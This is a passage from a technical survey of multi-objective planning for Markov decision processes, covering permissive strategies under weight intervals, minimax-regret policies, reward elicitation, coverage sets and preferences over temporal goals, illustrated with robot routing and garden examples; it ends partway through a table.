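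Chen and Parker's correctness proof needs two repairs. They state in their appendix that the cost inequalities hold only for the exact lowest and highest costs, but smaller values of μ and larger values of ν also satisfy them. The guarantee still holds, because it requires only that μ be at most the true minimum and ν at least the true maximum, which is the case in any solution. Dräger and colleagues state their lemma in this weaker form.

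The other error affects which multi-strategy the solver returns. The penalty is defined to count forbidden actions only in states that the robot can reach, but the program counts them in every state. Suppose a road leads into a district of one-way streets with ten junctions and two exits at each, and leaving everything open would break the risk limit. The designer could either close the road, forbidding one action, or close three exits while keeping all ten junctions reachable, forbidding three. Closing the road has the lower penalty under the definition. In the program, however, closing the road also forbids the twenty exits behind it, which raises the count to 21, so the solver closes the three exits instead. This arguably leaves the operator more freedom, but it is not the multi-strategy that the theorem guarantees.

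### Sound plans that nobody would want

The box for the rescue robot contains the point (8.89, 1.12). A route with these costs would be as long as the safe route and as risky as the short one, so both optimal routes dominate it. At equal weights its weighted cost is about 5.0, against 3.89 for the short route. It would not be optimal at any admissible weight, but a multi-strategy that allowed it would still be sound. Since the program rewards every additional action, the solver would add such a route if the map contained one. The published solution has no bad routes because this map has none with costs inside the box.

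Dominated plans can also arise from combining good actions. Suppose a robot crosses two districts, and the weight on distance lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Each district has a shortcut that passes one fire zone. The first shortcut saves one block and the second saves three. At a weight of 0.6 the robot should take both shortcuts, and at 0.2 neither. The box therefore extends from zero to four extra blocks and from zero to two fire zones, and a menu that allows everything is sound. But the robot may then take only the first shortcut, which leaves it with three extra blocks and one fire zone, when taking only the second would have left it with one extra block and the same risk. No multi-strategy can permit the other three plans and exclude this one, because the menu in the second district can't depend on what the robot did in the first.

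Wide boxes rule out very little. If the delivery robot's weight on time lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the extreme weights select routes C and A, with costs of (9, 1) and (2, 8). All four routes fit between these limits, so the multi-strategy allows them all, including D, which no weight selects. It would also allow a route costing (9, 8).

"Sound" therefore means only that every expected cost stays within the range spanned by the policies found at the extreme weights. A compliant policy need not be Pareto-optimal, or even close to the best for any admissible weight.

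### An optimum that the extreme weights miss

With three objectives, the box can also exclude a policy that belongs in it. Let each weight lie between 1/6 and 2/3. If one weight is 2/3, the other two must both be 1/6, so there are three extreme weight vectors. Suppose the robot has four plans with the following costs, all to be minimised.

| Plan | Costs | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) | (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
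|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (1, 2.7, 2.7) | **1.57** | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.13 |
| F | (1.9, 1, 3.3) | 1.98 | **1.53** | 2.68 | 2.07 |
| G | (1.9, 3.3, 1) | 1.98 | 2.68 | **1.53** | 2.07 |
| H | (2, 2, 2) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | **2.00** |

The extreme weights select E, F and G, so the program limits the first cost to between 1 and 1.9. Plan H is the best of the four at equal weights, but the program excludes it because its first cost is 2.

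*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves a general result that explains the gap. The weights for which a given point is optimal form a convex region, and the regions belonging to the corners of the front together cover all possible weights. A region need not include an extreme weight. H's region lies in the middle of the triangle of admissible weights and takes up about 13% of the triangle's area.

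With two objectives, the admissible weights lie on a line. As the weight on time rises, the best policy's time can only fall and its risk can only rise, so every optimum in between has costs inside the box, except when policies tie. For example, if the delivery robot's weight on time lies between 3/7 and 4/7, route B ties for best at both ends. An algorithm that returns B both times would shrink the box to a single point and exclude A and C.

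Chen and Parker define the limits using the Pareto-optimal points for all admissible weights. By that definition, the upper limit on the first cost is 2, and H is acceptable. Their algorithm uses only the extreme weights, so its box can be too small but never too large. The resulting multi-strategy is still sound, but it may not be the most permissive and may forbid the customer's favourite plan.

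In this example, a customer who had to give up H for the best of the other three plans would lose at most 0.11, or about 5%. The loss can be far greater with other costs. If E, F and G cost (0, 5, 5), (1.9, 0, 8) and (1.9, 8, 0), the extreme weights still select them and the program still rules out H, but at equal weights the best remaining plan costs 3.3, compared with 2 for H.

*Multiple Objective Linear Programming with Interval Criterion Weights* gives a method for finding the missing optima in linear problems. It converts a problem with interval weights into an ordinary problem with several objectives and no weights. The efficient corner solutions of the new problem are the ones that are optimal for some weights within the intervals. This conversion can work because every admissible weight vector is an average of the extreme ones. A designer can treat the weighted cost at each extreme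 weight as a new objective and trace the whole Pareto front for these objectives. The three columns for the extreme weights in the table are the new objectives. No plan dominates H on them, and H has the lowest average, so the search finds it. Recomputing the limits with H included raises the limit on the first cost to 2.

### How far the method scales

Chen and Parker tested their program on three families of models: a drone that works with a human operator to watch a road network, a scheduler that assigns tasks to processors, and a protocol by which agents form teams. They gave the solver an hour for each problem and ran every model with two sets of weight intervals. The table shows the largest model of each family, and the smaller team model for comparison.

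| Model | States | Intervals | Time | States with a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 113,901 | [0.1, 0.2], [0.8, 0.9] | 15.3 s | 1 |
| Drone | 113,901 | [0.1, 1], [0, 0.9] | 43.8 s | 5,996 |
| Scheduler | 57,086 | [0.8, 1], [0, 0.2] | 132.5 s | 7,939 |
| Scheduler | 57,086 | [0.1, 1], [0, 0.9] | 14.6 s | 23,605 |
| Teams | 1,847 | [0.8, 1], [0, 0.2] | 1.9 s | 146 |
| Teams | 1,847 | [0, 0.9], [0.1, 1] | 2.3 s | 189 |
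| Teams | 12,475 | both settings | over an hour | none found |

The paper's introduction mentions models with more than a million states, but the largest model in its results has 113,901. That is still large for a mixed-integer program, and the solver handled it in under a minute. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since the solver found no feasible multi-strategy within the hour for the team model with 12,475 states.

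As expected, wider intervals produced more choice in every case the solver finished. With narrow intervals, the drone's multi-strategy offered a choice in only one state, so it was almost a single policy. All these tests had two objectives, so, apart from ties, the algorithm could not have missed an optimum.

### What people made of the plans

Chen and Parker also recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw a grid map on which a robot should travel a short distance, avoid risk and collect packages. The researchers used four methods to ask how important these aims were: percentages, rating scales, comparisons of two aims by name, and comparisons of routes that each served one aim best. They combined the four resulting weight vectors into intervals and computed plans for three maps.

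On each map, participants first compared a plan based on their own answers with an arbitrary plan that broke their limits, without knowing which was which. They chose the preference-based plan 63% of the time (71%, 59% and 60% on the individual maps) and rated it more accurate and more satisfying. They then compared a single plan with a multi-strategy, drawn as a map with several possible routes. Participants found the multi-strategy more informative in 71% of answers and more satisfying in 56%, but they had no significant overall preference between the two. The reported test statistic corresponds to 153 votes out of 300 for the multi-strategy.

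The tests treat these 300 answers as independent, although each person gave three. The satisfaction result's test statistic of 4.32 is only just above the threshold of 3.84, so a correlation of about 0.06 between one person's answers would be enough to make the result insignificant. The 63% and 71% results would remain significant even if each person's three answers had been identical.

An arbitrary plan is also a weak baseline, and participants still picked it more than a third of the time. A harder test would have compared against a plan computed from one weight vector, such as the midpoint of the intervals. The study shows that asking people about their preferences improves the plan, but not that using intervals works better than using a single good estimate of the weights. Because there were three objectives, the algorithm could also have excluded some participants' best plans.

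### Single policies, lists and better menus

An interval of weights can also yield a single solution instead of a menu. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) surveys robust optimisation, which does this by guarding against the worst admissible weights. If the delivery robot's weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst weighted costs are 5.6 for A, 4.6 for B, 5.8 for C and 5.2 for D, so the robot would take B. The survey also describes a method that narrows the set of weights by asking for pairwise comparisons.

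A designer can also prepare a list of complete policies. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) does this for trucks that trade safety against time and energy. It approximates a convex coverage set, a smallest set of policies that contains an optimal one for every weight vector. For the delivery robot, that set would be A, B and C. A list avoids the bad combinations that menus allow, but the driver has to choose a whole policy instead of deciding at each junction.

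Recent work on menus has mostly dealt with uncertain models. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) assumes that the transition probabilities lie in intervals and that the requirement is fixed, such as reaching the goal with probability at least 0.65. Its menus meet the requirement for every admissible set of probabilities. At states with a choice, the menus kept between 67% and almost 100% of the available actions, whereas a single policy keeps between 24% and 50%. Running time again depended little on model size, since one model with 113,036 states took 3 seconds and another with 567 states took 43 minutes.

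Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, replace the fixed requirement with a limit on loss. In every plausible model, each compliant policy must come within a set amount of the best achievable result. They apply this to blood pressure treatment. Each menu offers several drug combinations, and the uncertainty is about patients' future blood pressure and cholesterol. With a loss limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about eleven days in full health, they could guarantee a real choice for 93.6% of the 32 million American adults with more than one admissible treatment. When they ignored forecast uncertainty, their construction met the limit for only 0.2%.

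Checking only extreme models can miss the largest loss here too. In one of Song and Marrero's examples, the largest loss at the corners of the set of transition probabilities is about 1.43, but a point inside the set gives a loss of about 1.63. They also prove that finding a model that exceeds the loss limit is NP-hard, even when the menu has only one action in every state.

Uncertain weights are easier to handle in this respect. They fit Song and Marrero's framework because a weight vector determines the combined reward of every action. A fixed policy's loss is its weighted cost minus the best achievable cost under the same weights. The first term is linear in the weights and the second is a minimum of linear functions, so the loss is convex and reaches its maximum at an extreme weight. Checking the extreme weights is therefore enough to find a policy's worst loss, although it is not enough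 to compute the box.

A loss limit changes the outcome of both examples. For the rescue robot, a limit of 0.6 keeps the short route and the safe route, whose worst losses are 0.45 and 0.56, and excludes a route with cost vector (8.89, 1.12), whose worst loss is 1.1. Among the four plans with three objectives, the worst losses are 0.88 for E, 1.15 for F and G, and 0.47 for H. A limit of 0.5 leaves only H, which Chen and Parker's algorithm forbids and minimax regret would select.

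## Sets of reward functions and the worst-case regret

To find a plan's worst loss, a designer needs only a set of cost functions that the customer might have and the lowest achievable cost under each. The set doesn't have to come from weight intervals. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities but knows only that the reward function r, which gives a number for each state and action, lies in a feasible set 𝓡. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so the controller now maximises.

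The feasible set is a bounded polytope consisting of every r that satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities. Weight intervals fit this form because a weighted sum is linear in the weights. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) lists other sources of inequalities, such as an expert's bounds, a customer's comparisons and observed behaviour. Suppose a customer prefers a run with ten blocks and three fire zones to a run with sixteen blocks and one fire zone. If the penalty is x for each block and y for each fire zone, then 10x + 3y ≤ 16x + y, so the penalty for a fire zone is at most that for three blocks.

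### Regret and its rivals

The occupancy frequency f(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted by a factor γ. It is the discounted version of the variable y(s, a) in the linear program for a fixed weight. The policy's expected total reward is r·f, the sum of r(s, a)f(s, a) over all states and actions. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope F. Regan and Boutilier define regret in three stages:

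- The **regret** of f under r is R(f, r) = max r·g − r·f, with the maximum over all g in F. It is the loss compared with the best policy for r.
- The **maximum regret** of f is MR(f, 𝓡) = max R(f, r), over all r in 𝓡.
- The **minimax regret** is MMR(𝓡) = min MR(f, 𝓡), over all f in F.

If a policy has maximum regret δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ in expectation, whichever feasible reward function is true. Regan and Boutilier trace the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

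The main alternatives to minimizing worst-case regret are the worst-case and expected-value criteria. The worst-case criterion picks the policy with the highest guaranteed value, max over f of min over r of r·f. The expected-value criterion requires a probability distribution over 𝓡. Since r·f is linear in r, its expectation is the average reward function times f, so the designer can plan using that average.

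The three criteria can select different controllers for the delivery robot. If the weight w on time lies between 0.2 and 0.5, cost and regret each reach their maximum at an end of that interval.

| Route | Cost at 0.2 | Cost at 0.5 | Worst cost | Regret at 0.2 | Regret at 0.5 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| B | 4.2 | 4.5 | **4.5** | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
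| C | 2.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| D | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

B has the lowest worst-case cost. Compared with C, its cost is 0.5 lower for a customer with w = 0.5 but 1.6 higher for a customer with w = 0.2. C is the minimax regret choice. Expected cost depends only on the average weight, and C has the lowest whenever that average is below 3/7. If every weight in the interval is equally likely, the average is 0.35, and the expected cost is 3.8 for C and 4.35 for B.

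Randomising lowers the maximum regret further. If the robot takes C with probability 16/21 (about 0.76) and B otherwise, its expected regret is about 0.38 at both ends of the interval. This bound applies to the average over draws, so a customer with w = 0.2 still loses 1.6 if the draw selects B.

The same mixture has the lowest expected cost under the distribution an adversary would choose to maximise the robot's regret, which sets w = 0.2 with probability 5/21 and w = 0.5 with probability 16/21. The average weight is then 3/7, where B and C tie. So a designer who minimises maximum regret acts as if they believed w followed this most damaging distribution.

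### Which criterion for which ignorance

Worst-case cost makes sense if the total matters in itself, for example when a customer has a fixed budget and doesn't yet know the prices. Grand-Clément shows that it is also convenient to compute. An optimal memoryless policy always exists, though it may have to randomise, and efficient algorithms can find the worst reward function when 𝓡 is a polyhedron.

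Minimizing the worst-case cost is a poor fit for uncertainty about preferences, because it depends on costs that the robot can't change. Suppose all four routes end on the same bridge, which adds 4 points of risk. The worst cost is now 7.4 for B and 7.0 for C, so the robot switches to C. The bridge doesn't change the differences between the routes, so it has no effect on regret.

Both criteria still depend on how the designer scales the weights. If a minute always counts as 1 and only the value of a point of risk varies, the worst costs are 21 for B and 13 for C. The worst-case choice then switches to C again. Minimax regret still selects C, but the best mixture now uses C with probability 0.89.

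One problem with regret is that it depends on options that nobody takes. Suppose a new route opens with a time of 1 and a risk of 5.5. Its weighted sum of time and risk is 3.25 at w = 0.5, which raises C's maximum regret to 1.75. B's stays at 1.6, and the new route's is 2.0. A robot that may not randomise would therefore switch from C to B when the new route opens, without ever taking the new route.

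If the customer has a definite trade-off but the designer can't assign probabilities to the possibilities, minimax regret seems the best of the three, because it limits how much the customer could fairly complain about afterwards. Expected value is better when the probabilities are well founded, as they might be for a company that has served thousands of customers and knows how their weights vary. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) proposes a compromise, which is to maximize the value that a policy can guarantee with a chosen probability. If w is uniform on the interval and the robot must pick a single route, this criterion selects B for a 90% guarantee and C for a 70% guarantee.

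None of these criteria gives a well-defined answer for an incomplete preference. The cost functions at w = 0.2 and w = 0.5 together represent such a preference, and multiplying the first by 0.1 leaves the preference unchanged. But the rescaling cuts B's regret at w = 0.2 from 1.6 to 0.16, so minimax regret now selects B.

### Computing a minimax-regret policy

Finding the policy means minimising δ subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every r in 𝓡 and every g in F. This linear program has infinitely many constraints but, as with weight intervals, only those at the corners of 𝓡 matter. A weight interval for two objectives has two corners, so the program is easy to solve. If 50 rewards each have their own interval, there are 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) proves that the general problem is NP-hard even when only the rewards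 are uncertain.

Dynamic programming doesn't help here, because splitting the problem into stages would allow the adversary to choose a different reward function at each stage. The robot would then have to guard against a customer who cares little about time in one district and a lot in the next. Regan and Boutilier therefore keep r fixed over the whole run and add constraints only as they need them:

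1. A master program finds the policy f with the lowest maximum regret against a short list of pairs (g, r), each made up of a reward function and its best policy.
2. A subproblem finds the pair that maximises the regret of f over the whole feasible set.
3. If this regret equals the master program's value, f is optimal. Otherwise the algorithm adds the new pair to the list and repeats.

Suppose the algorithm starts with route A in the delivery example. The subproblem finds a regret of 4.2 at w = 0.2, where C is best. With that pair added, the master program returns C with a value of 0. The subproblem then finds that C has a regret of 0.5 at w = 0.5, where B is best. With both pairs, the master program returns the mixture of C and B with a value of 0.38, and the subproblem finds no w at which the mixture has a higher regret. In every round, the master program's value is a lower bound on the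 minimax regret and the subproblem's value is an upper bound, so a designer who stops early knows how far from optimal the policy can be.

The subproblem is the hard part because it multiplies two unknowns, r and g. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable per state and action, which they could solve exactly only for small MDPs. A faster version allows fractional values for these variables. It may underestimate the maximum regret, and the algorithm may then fail to converge. However, the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10% in tests on random MDPs.

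### Choosing the next question

If the minimax regret is too high, the designer can ask the customer for more information. Regan and Boutilier use questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current interval for that reward. Each answer halves the interval. To avoid asking for numbers directly, the designer can rephrase the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

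The simplest way to choose a question is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier also propose a rule called the current-solution strategy, which uses the regret computation. It multiplies the width of each reward's interval by the larger of its occupancy frequencies under the current policy f and the adversary's policy g, then asks about the reward with the highest product. A reward that neither policy collects can't affect the difference between them, so there is no point in asking about it yet.

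The experiments tested both rules on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, five actions and 50 unknown rewards. Each rule was paired with minimax-regret policies and with worst-case policies. Minimax regret with the current-solution strategy reached zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average, or less than two per reward. It found a near-optimal policy within 50 questions and needed the rest to prove that the policy was good. At the end, the total width of the reward intervals was still 67.8% of its original value. Asking about the widest interval reduced the total width to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly. After the first few questions, the regret-based method also had better worst-case values than the policies chosen to maximise the worst case, because it had asked more useful questions.

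The second test involved allocating three units of computing resources between two servers, with 90 states, ten actions and 900 rewards. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions. These questions covered only 106.5 rewards on average, or 12% of them, whereas worst-case policies with the same questioning rule led to questions about 68%.

The simulated customers in these tests always answered correctly, but real people make mistakes, and one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward function. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. They also suggest treating "I'm not sure" as indifference and restricting the reward to a narrow band around b. If a customer finds the options incomparable, this would record a precise trade-off that they don't have.

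The delivery robot example shows that a designer may not need to know w precisely to choose the best route. Choosing between B and C reveals whether w is above or below 3/7, and after either answer one route has zero regret. No further question could improve the choice of route, even though the interval for w is still at least 0.07 wide.

### Listing every policy that could be optimal

Another approach is to list all policies that are optimal for some feasible reward function. A linear program by Xu and Mannor then finds the mixture of these policies with the lowest maximum regret. The program doesn't need to include any other policy, because some mixture of the listed policies is at least as good under every feasible reward function, just as a coin toss between A and B is better than D.

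This shortcut requires randomisation. If three policies have costs of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (5.5, 5.5) and the weights are unrestricted, the third policy is never optimal. But it has the lowest maximum regret, at 5.5 against 10 for each of the others. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two would reduce the maximum regret to 5.

The list can contain as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to each state. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, use the fact that a policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action would improve it. For a fixed policy, this condition is a set of linear inequalities in r. Each policy is therefore optimal on a polytope of reward functions, and these polytopes together fill 𝓡. The algorithm starts with any feasible reward function, solves the MDP and computes the polytope of the resulting policy.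 It then steps across each face, solves the MDP again and continues until it finds no new policies. For the delivery robot, it would start with C, cross the boundary at w = 3/7, find B and stop.

An earlier method by Regan and Boutilier solves linear programs that grow with every policy found. In Oh and Kim's algorithm, the work per policy doesn't depend on how many have already been found, so the total time is linear in the number of policies. They also tested a faster version that follows random straight lines through 𝓡 and records the policies it finds along them. The table shows how long each method took to get within 1% of the minimax regret. All the MDPs had five actions.

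| States | Dimension of 𝓡 | Policies on the full list (average) | Random lines | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 0.3 s | 2.6 s |
| 32 | 3 | 716 | 4.0 s | over 20 min |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 | 26.2 s | over 20 min |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 | 32.5 s | over 20 min |

In the last row, the algorithm needed only about 842 of the 10,697 policies. But all these problems have very few unknown parameters, so they are closer to a trade-off between a few objectives than to Regan and Boutilier's experiments, which had 50 separate rewards.

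### Preparing policies in advance

If the customer will name a weight before departure, the designer can prepare a coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every possible weight, instead of a single policy. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that this set can be smaller than the set of all policies that are optimal for some weight. At w = 3/7, for example, every mixture of B and C is optimal, but a coverage set needs only B and C themselves.

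The contents of a coverage set depend on the customer's possible utility functions. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes weighted sums from arbitrary increasing functions. For weighted sums, a convex coverage set is enough, and limiting the delivery robot's w to between 0.2 and 0.5 reduces that set to B and C. For arbitrary increasing functions, the set must cover the whole Pareto front, which includes D if the robot may not randomise.

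Even a convex coverage set may be too large if someone has to test or approve every policy. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) therefore fix the number k of policies in advance and minimise the maximum regret when the user picks the best of the k. If the delivery robot's weight can be anything from 0 to 1, the best single route is B, with a maximum regret of 3. The best pair is A and C, with a maximum regret of 0.5, and three routes reduce it to zero. B is the best single route but is not in the best pair, so adding policies one at a time can give a poor set.

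Lutz and colleagues consider a finite list of models that may differ in rewards, transition probabilities or both. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1 if policies must be deterministic and memoryless. Their proof encodes a logical formula in the models. In each state, the policy sets one variable to true or false, and each model gives a reward of 1 if these choices satisfy one clause of the formula. A policy with zero regret in all models exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a further hardness result for a single policy when the uncertainty set is an arbitrary polytope.

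In the experiments, going from one policy to two always reduced regret the most, and on two of the six types of problem it removed regret entirely. In one type, machine maintenance, only the costs of labour and materials were uncertain, and a policy for the average costs had a worst-case regret only 5% to 8% above the optimum. The gap was much larger in a taxi problem with uncertain passengers, where planning for the average model gave a regret of 35.4, compared with an optimum of 12.5.

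Learned controllers can store a family of policies in a single neural network. Chen and colleagues treat this as a special case of reward-free reinforcement learning, in which a controller explores without a reward and must later act well for whatever reward function it receives. Their method trains two networks, F and B. For a given reward function, it computes a vector z, the average over stored experience of B(s, a) times the reward. The controller then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. The networks approximate the occupancy frequencies of the best policy for each reward function, and the dot product of rewards and frequencies, r·f, gives the policy's value. A new weight vector changes only z, so the controller needs no further training.

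A purely reward-free version performed poorly because it trained on reward functions that had little to do with the task. Chen and colleagues instead drew random weight vectors during training and computed z from small random samples of experience. After 3 million training steps on simulated robots with up to five objectives, this version matched or outperformed the other methods on nearly every measure. Its performance also fell little when the training weights were limited to each objective by itself and one equal weighting of them all, whereas the two strongest competing methods became clearly worse. These results are averages over randomly drawn weights, so they don't guarantee a good policy for any particular customer.

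### One guarantee for all preferences

*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) analyzes how much data such a guarantee requires. The setting is an MDP with S states, A actions, unknown transition probabilities and m known reward functions with values between 0 and 1. The learner can query a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. It must then supply a rule that assigns a policy to every weight vector w, and each policy may lose at most ε from any starting state.

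The guarantee is uniform, so a single dataset must work for all weight vectors. A pointwise guarantee, which covers each weight vector separately, is weaker. Suppose there are four equally likely datasets and four weight vectors, and each dataset leads to a bad policy for a different vector. Every weight vector then gets a good policy with probability 3/4, but no dataset works for all four. A customer who looked at the policies before choosing a weight vector could always choose the one with the bad policy.

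Knowing the best policy for each objective isn't enough either. In Wang's example, three actions have rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). The third action isn't the best for either objective, but at equal weights it earns 0.6, while the other two and any mixture of those two earn 0.5.

Let H = 1/(1 − γ), and let N* be the smallest number of queries that always suffices for the uniform guarantee with probability at least 3/4, whatever the transition probabilities and the known reward functions. Wang's theorem states that there are universal constants c, C > 0 such that, for S ≥ 3, A ≥ 2, m ≥ 1, H ≥ 2 and 0 < ε ≤ H/4096,

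c · (SAH³/ε²) · κ/L_A ≤ N* ≤ C · (SAH³/ε²) · κL³,

where κ = min{S, log(em)}, L = log(eSAH²/ε) and L_A = 1 + log log(eᵉA), with natural logarithms. If m is at least a sufficiently large constant times log(A + 1), the lower bound holds without L_A, after an adjustment of c.

The number of objectives, m, appears only in κ. Going from two objectives to ten raises log(em) from about 1.7 to 3.3, so the amount of data needed roughly doubles, whereas earlier bounds grew in proportion to m. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) proves a bound that also grows with the logarithm of the number of reward functions. That bound applies to a finite list of known reward functions and a learner that has to explore by running whole episodes, and it counts data in different units. Covering all the weighted combinations therefore requires much less additional data than one might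 expect for an infinite set of preferences.

The logarithm comes from an approximation argument. If one draws k of the m reward functions at random, with the weights as probabilities, their plain average is close to the weighted sum. About log(4SA)/(2η²) draws are enough for an error of at most η at every state and action, whatever m is. There are at most mᵏ such averages, and the required data grows with the logarithm of their number, which is at most k log m. Wang applies this argument to a series of increasingly fine approximations, because applying it once at the finest level would add a factor of about H²/ε². The cap at S comes from a different procedure, which plans directly for the requested reward function and works for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. This is the reward-free guarantee again, and the procedure needs less data once m is exponentially large in S.

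The theorem describes how the data requirement grows, but it is not a practical guide to how many samples to collect. Regan and Boutilier's random MDPs are small, with ten states and five actions, and at γ = 0.95 total rewards can reach 20. For an MDP of this size, the better of Wang's two procedures needs about 9 × 10¹¹ simulator queries to guarantee an error of at most 1 with probability 3/4. The bounds also exclude the computing time needed to store the rule and find a policy for each new weight.

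## Partial orders over temporal goals and the policies they recommend

Weight intervals and sets of reward functions describe a preference with numbers, even if only loosely. Some customers can say only which results they prefer. They may also have temporal goals, which concern the order of events.

The usual synthesis problem takes a single temporal specification. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), the designer looks for behaviour that is certain to satisfy it, satisfies it while optimising some other quantity, or satisfies it to the highest possible degree. In *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) start from several goals and a partial order that may leave some of them unranked, and compute a policy that no other policy beats under that order. To compare policies, they have to extend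 the ranking from goals to runs and then from runs to policies, and both steps involve judgements that the customer never made.

### A garden with four goals

In their example, Bob grows tulips, daisies and orchids in his garden. A bee robot pollinates the flowers and has enough battery for 12 time steps. A bird roams the south-east of the garden, and whenever it shares a cell with the robot, the robot has to hide until the bird leaves. The robot also can't pollinate in the rain. It is dry at the start, with a 0.2 chance of rain at the next step, and this chance rises by 0.2 with every dry step. Once it rains, the chance of the rain stopping rises in the same way, so a shower lasts at most five steps.

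Tulips have a shorter life than the other flowers, so Bob distinguishes four goals:

- p₁: pollinate tulips first, then at least one other type.
- p₂: pollinate two types, starting with daisies or orchids.
- p₃: pollinate only tulips.
- p₄: pollinate nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids.

Bob ranks p₁ highest and p₄ lowest, and he finds p₂ and p₃ incomparable. The ranking of outcomes for the clinic and school parcels had the same shape.

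The battery always runs out, so every run is finite, and the goals are formulas of linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf). Goal p₁, for example, is

(¬d ∧ ¬o) U (t ∧ ○◇(d ∨ o)),

where t, d and o mean that the robot pollinates tulips, daisies or orchids, U is "until", ○ is "at the next step" and ◇ is "eventually". In words, the robot leaves daisies and orchids alone until it pollinates tulips, and it pollinates daisies or orchids at some later step.

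### Judging a run by its best goals

Each run in the garden satisfies exactly one of the four goals, so Bob's ranking of goals is also a ranking of runs. But goals often overlap. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner prefers a clean living room to a clean bedroom (*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, 2025). If the battery lasts, the robot can clean both, and the owner's ranking doesn't cover that case.

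Rahmani and colleagues judge such a run by the most preferred goals that it satisfies. For a run w, they take all the goals that w satisfies and delete any goal that is worse than another one on the list. The remaining set, MP(w), contains only goals that are incomparable with one another. Then w₁ is at least as good as w₂ if

for every φ in MP(w₁) there is some φ′ in MP(w₂) such that φ is at least as good as φ′.

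Two runs are equally good if they have the same set MP, and they are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other. Cleaning both rooms is therefore as good as cleaning only the living room, because the living room is the best goal achieved in both cases, and the robot has no reason to go on to the bedroom. An owner who wants both rooms cleaned has to add "both rooms" as a goal and rank it at the top.

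The rule gives the wrong result when the two goals are incomparable. Suppose the delivery robot's goals are "the clinic's parcel arrives" and "the school's parcel arrives", and the customer does not rank them. A run that delivers only the clinic's parcel has MP = {clinic}, and a run that delivers both has MP = {clinic, school}. The clinic-only run is at least as good as the other, because its single goal is also in the other run's set and every goal is at least as good as itself. The run that delivers both is not at least as good as the clinic-only run, because the school goal is not at least as good as anything in {clinic}. By this definition, delivering one parcel is strictly better than delivering both, so a robot that has delivered the clinic's parcel should not deliver the school's.

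This happens because every goal in MP(w₁) must match or beat some goal in MP(w₂), so adding a goal to MP(w₁) that is incomparable to all those in MP(w₂) makes the condition fail. It would help to reverse the condition and require that for every goal in MP(w₂), some goal in MP(w₁) is at least as good. Delivering both parcels would then rank above delivering one. The reversed condition would be wrong for a customer whose goals undermine each other, such as receiving two medicines that no patient should take together.

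The customer can also fix the problem without changing the definition, by adding "both parcels arrive" as a third goal and ranking it above each of the other two. A run that delivers both parcels then satisfies all three goals, but MP contains only the new one. Since "both" is better than "clinic", delivering both is strictly better than delivering only the clinic's parcel, and the same holds for the school. The new goal has to rank above both old ones because, if the customer ranks it only above the clinic goal, the school goal stays in MP and delivering only the school's parcel still beats delivering both.

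This repair becomes laborious when there are many incomparable goals. Three goals need four additions, one for each pair and one for all three. For n goals the number is 2ⁿ − n − 1, which is 1,013 for ten goals. It may be easier to write goals that exclude one another, as Bob did.

*Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) uses a different rule, under which w₁ is strictly better than w₂ if some goal in MP(w₁) is better than some goal in MP(w₂) and no goal in MP(w₂) is better than any goal in MP(w₁). This makes "clinic only" and "both" incomparable, which is less harmful but still isn't what the customer means.

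Kulkarni and Fu's rule can also rank runs in a circle. Suppose a robot can mop or sweep each of three rooms, mopping a room is better than sweeping it, and jobs in different rooms are incomparable. There are three runs:

| Run | Mops | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| K | kitchen | bathroom |
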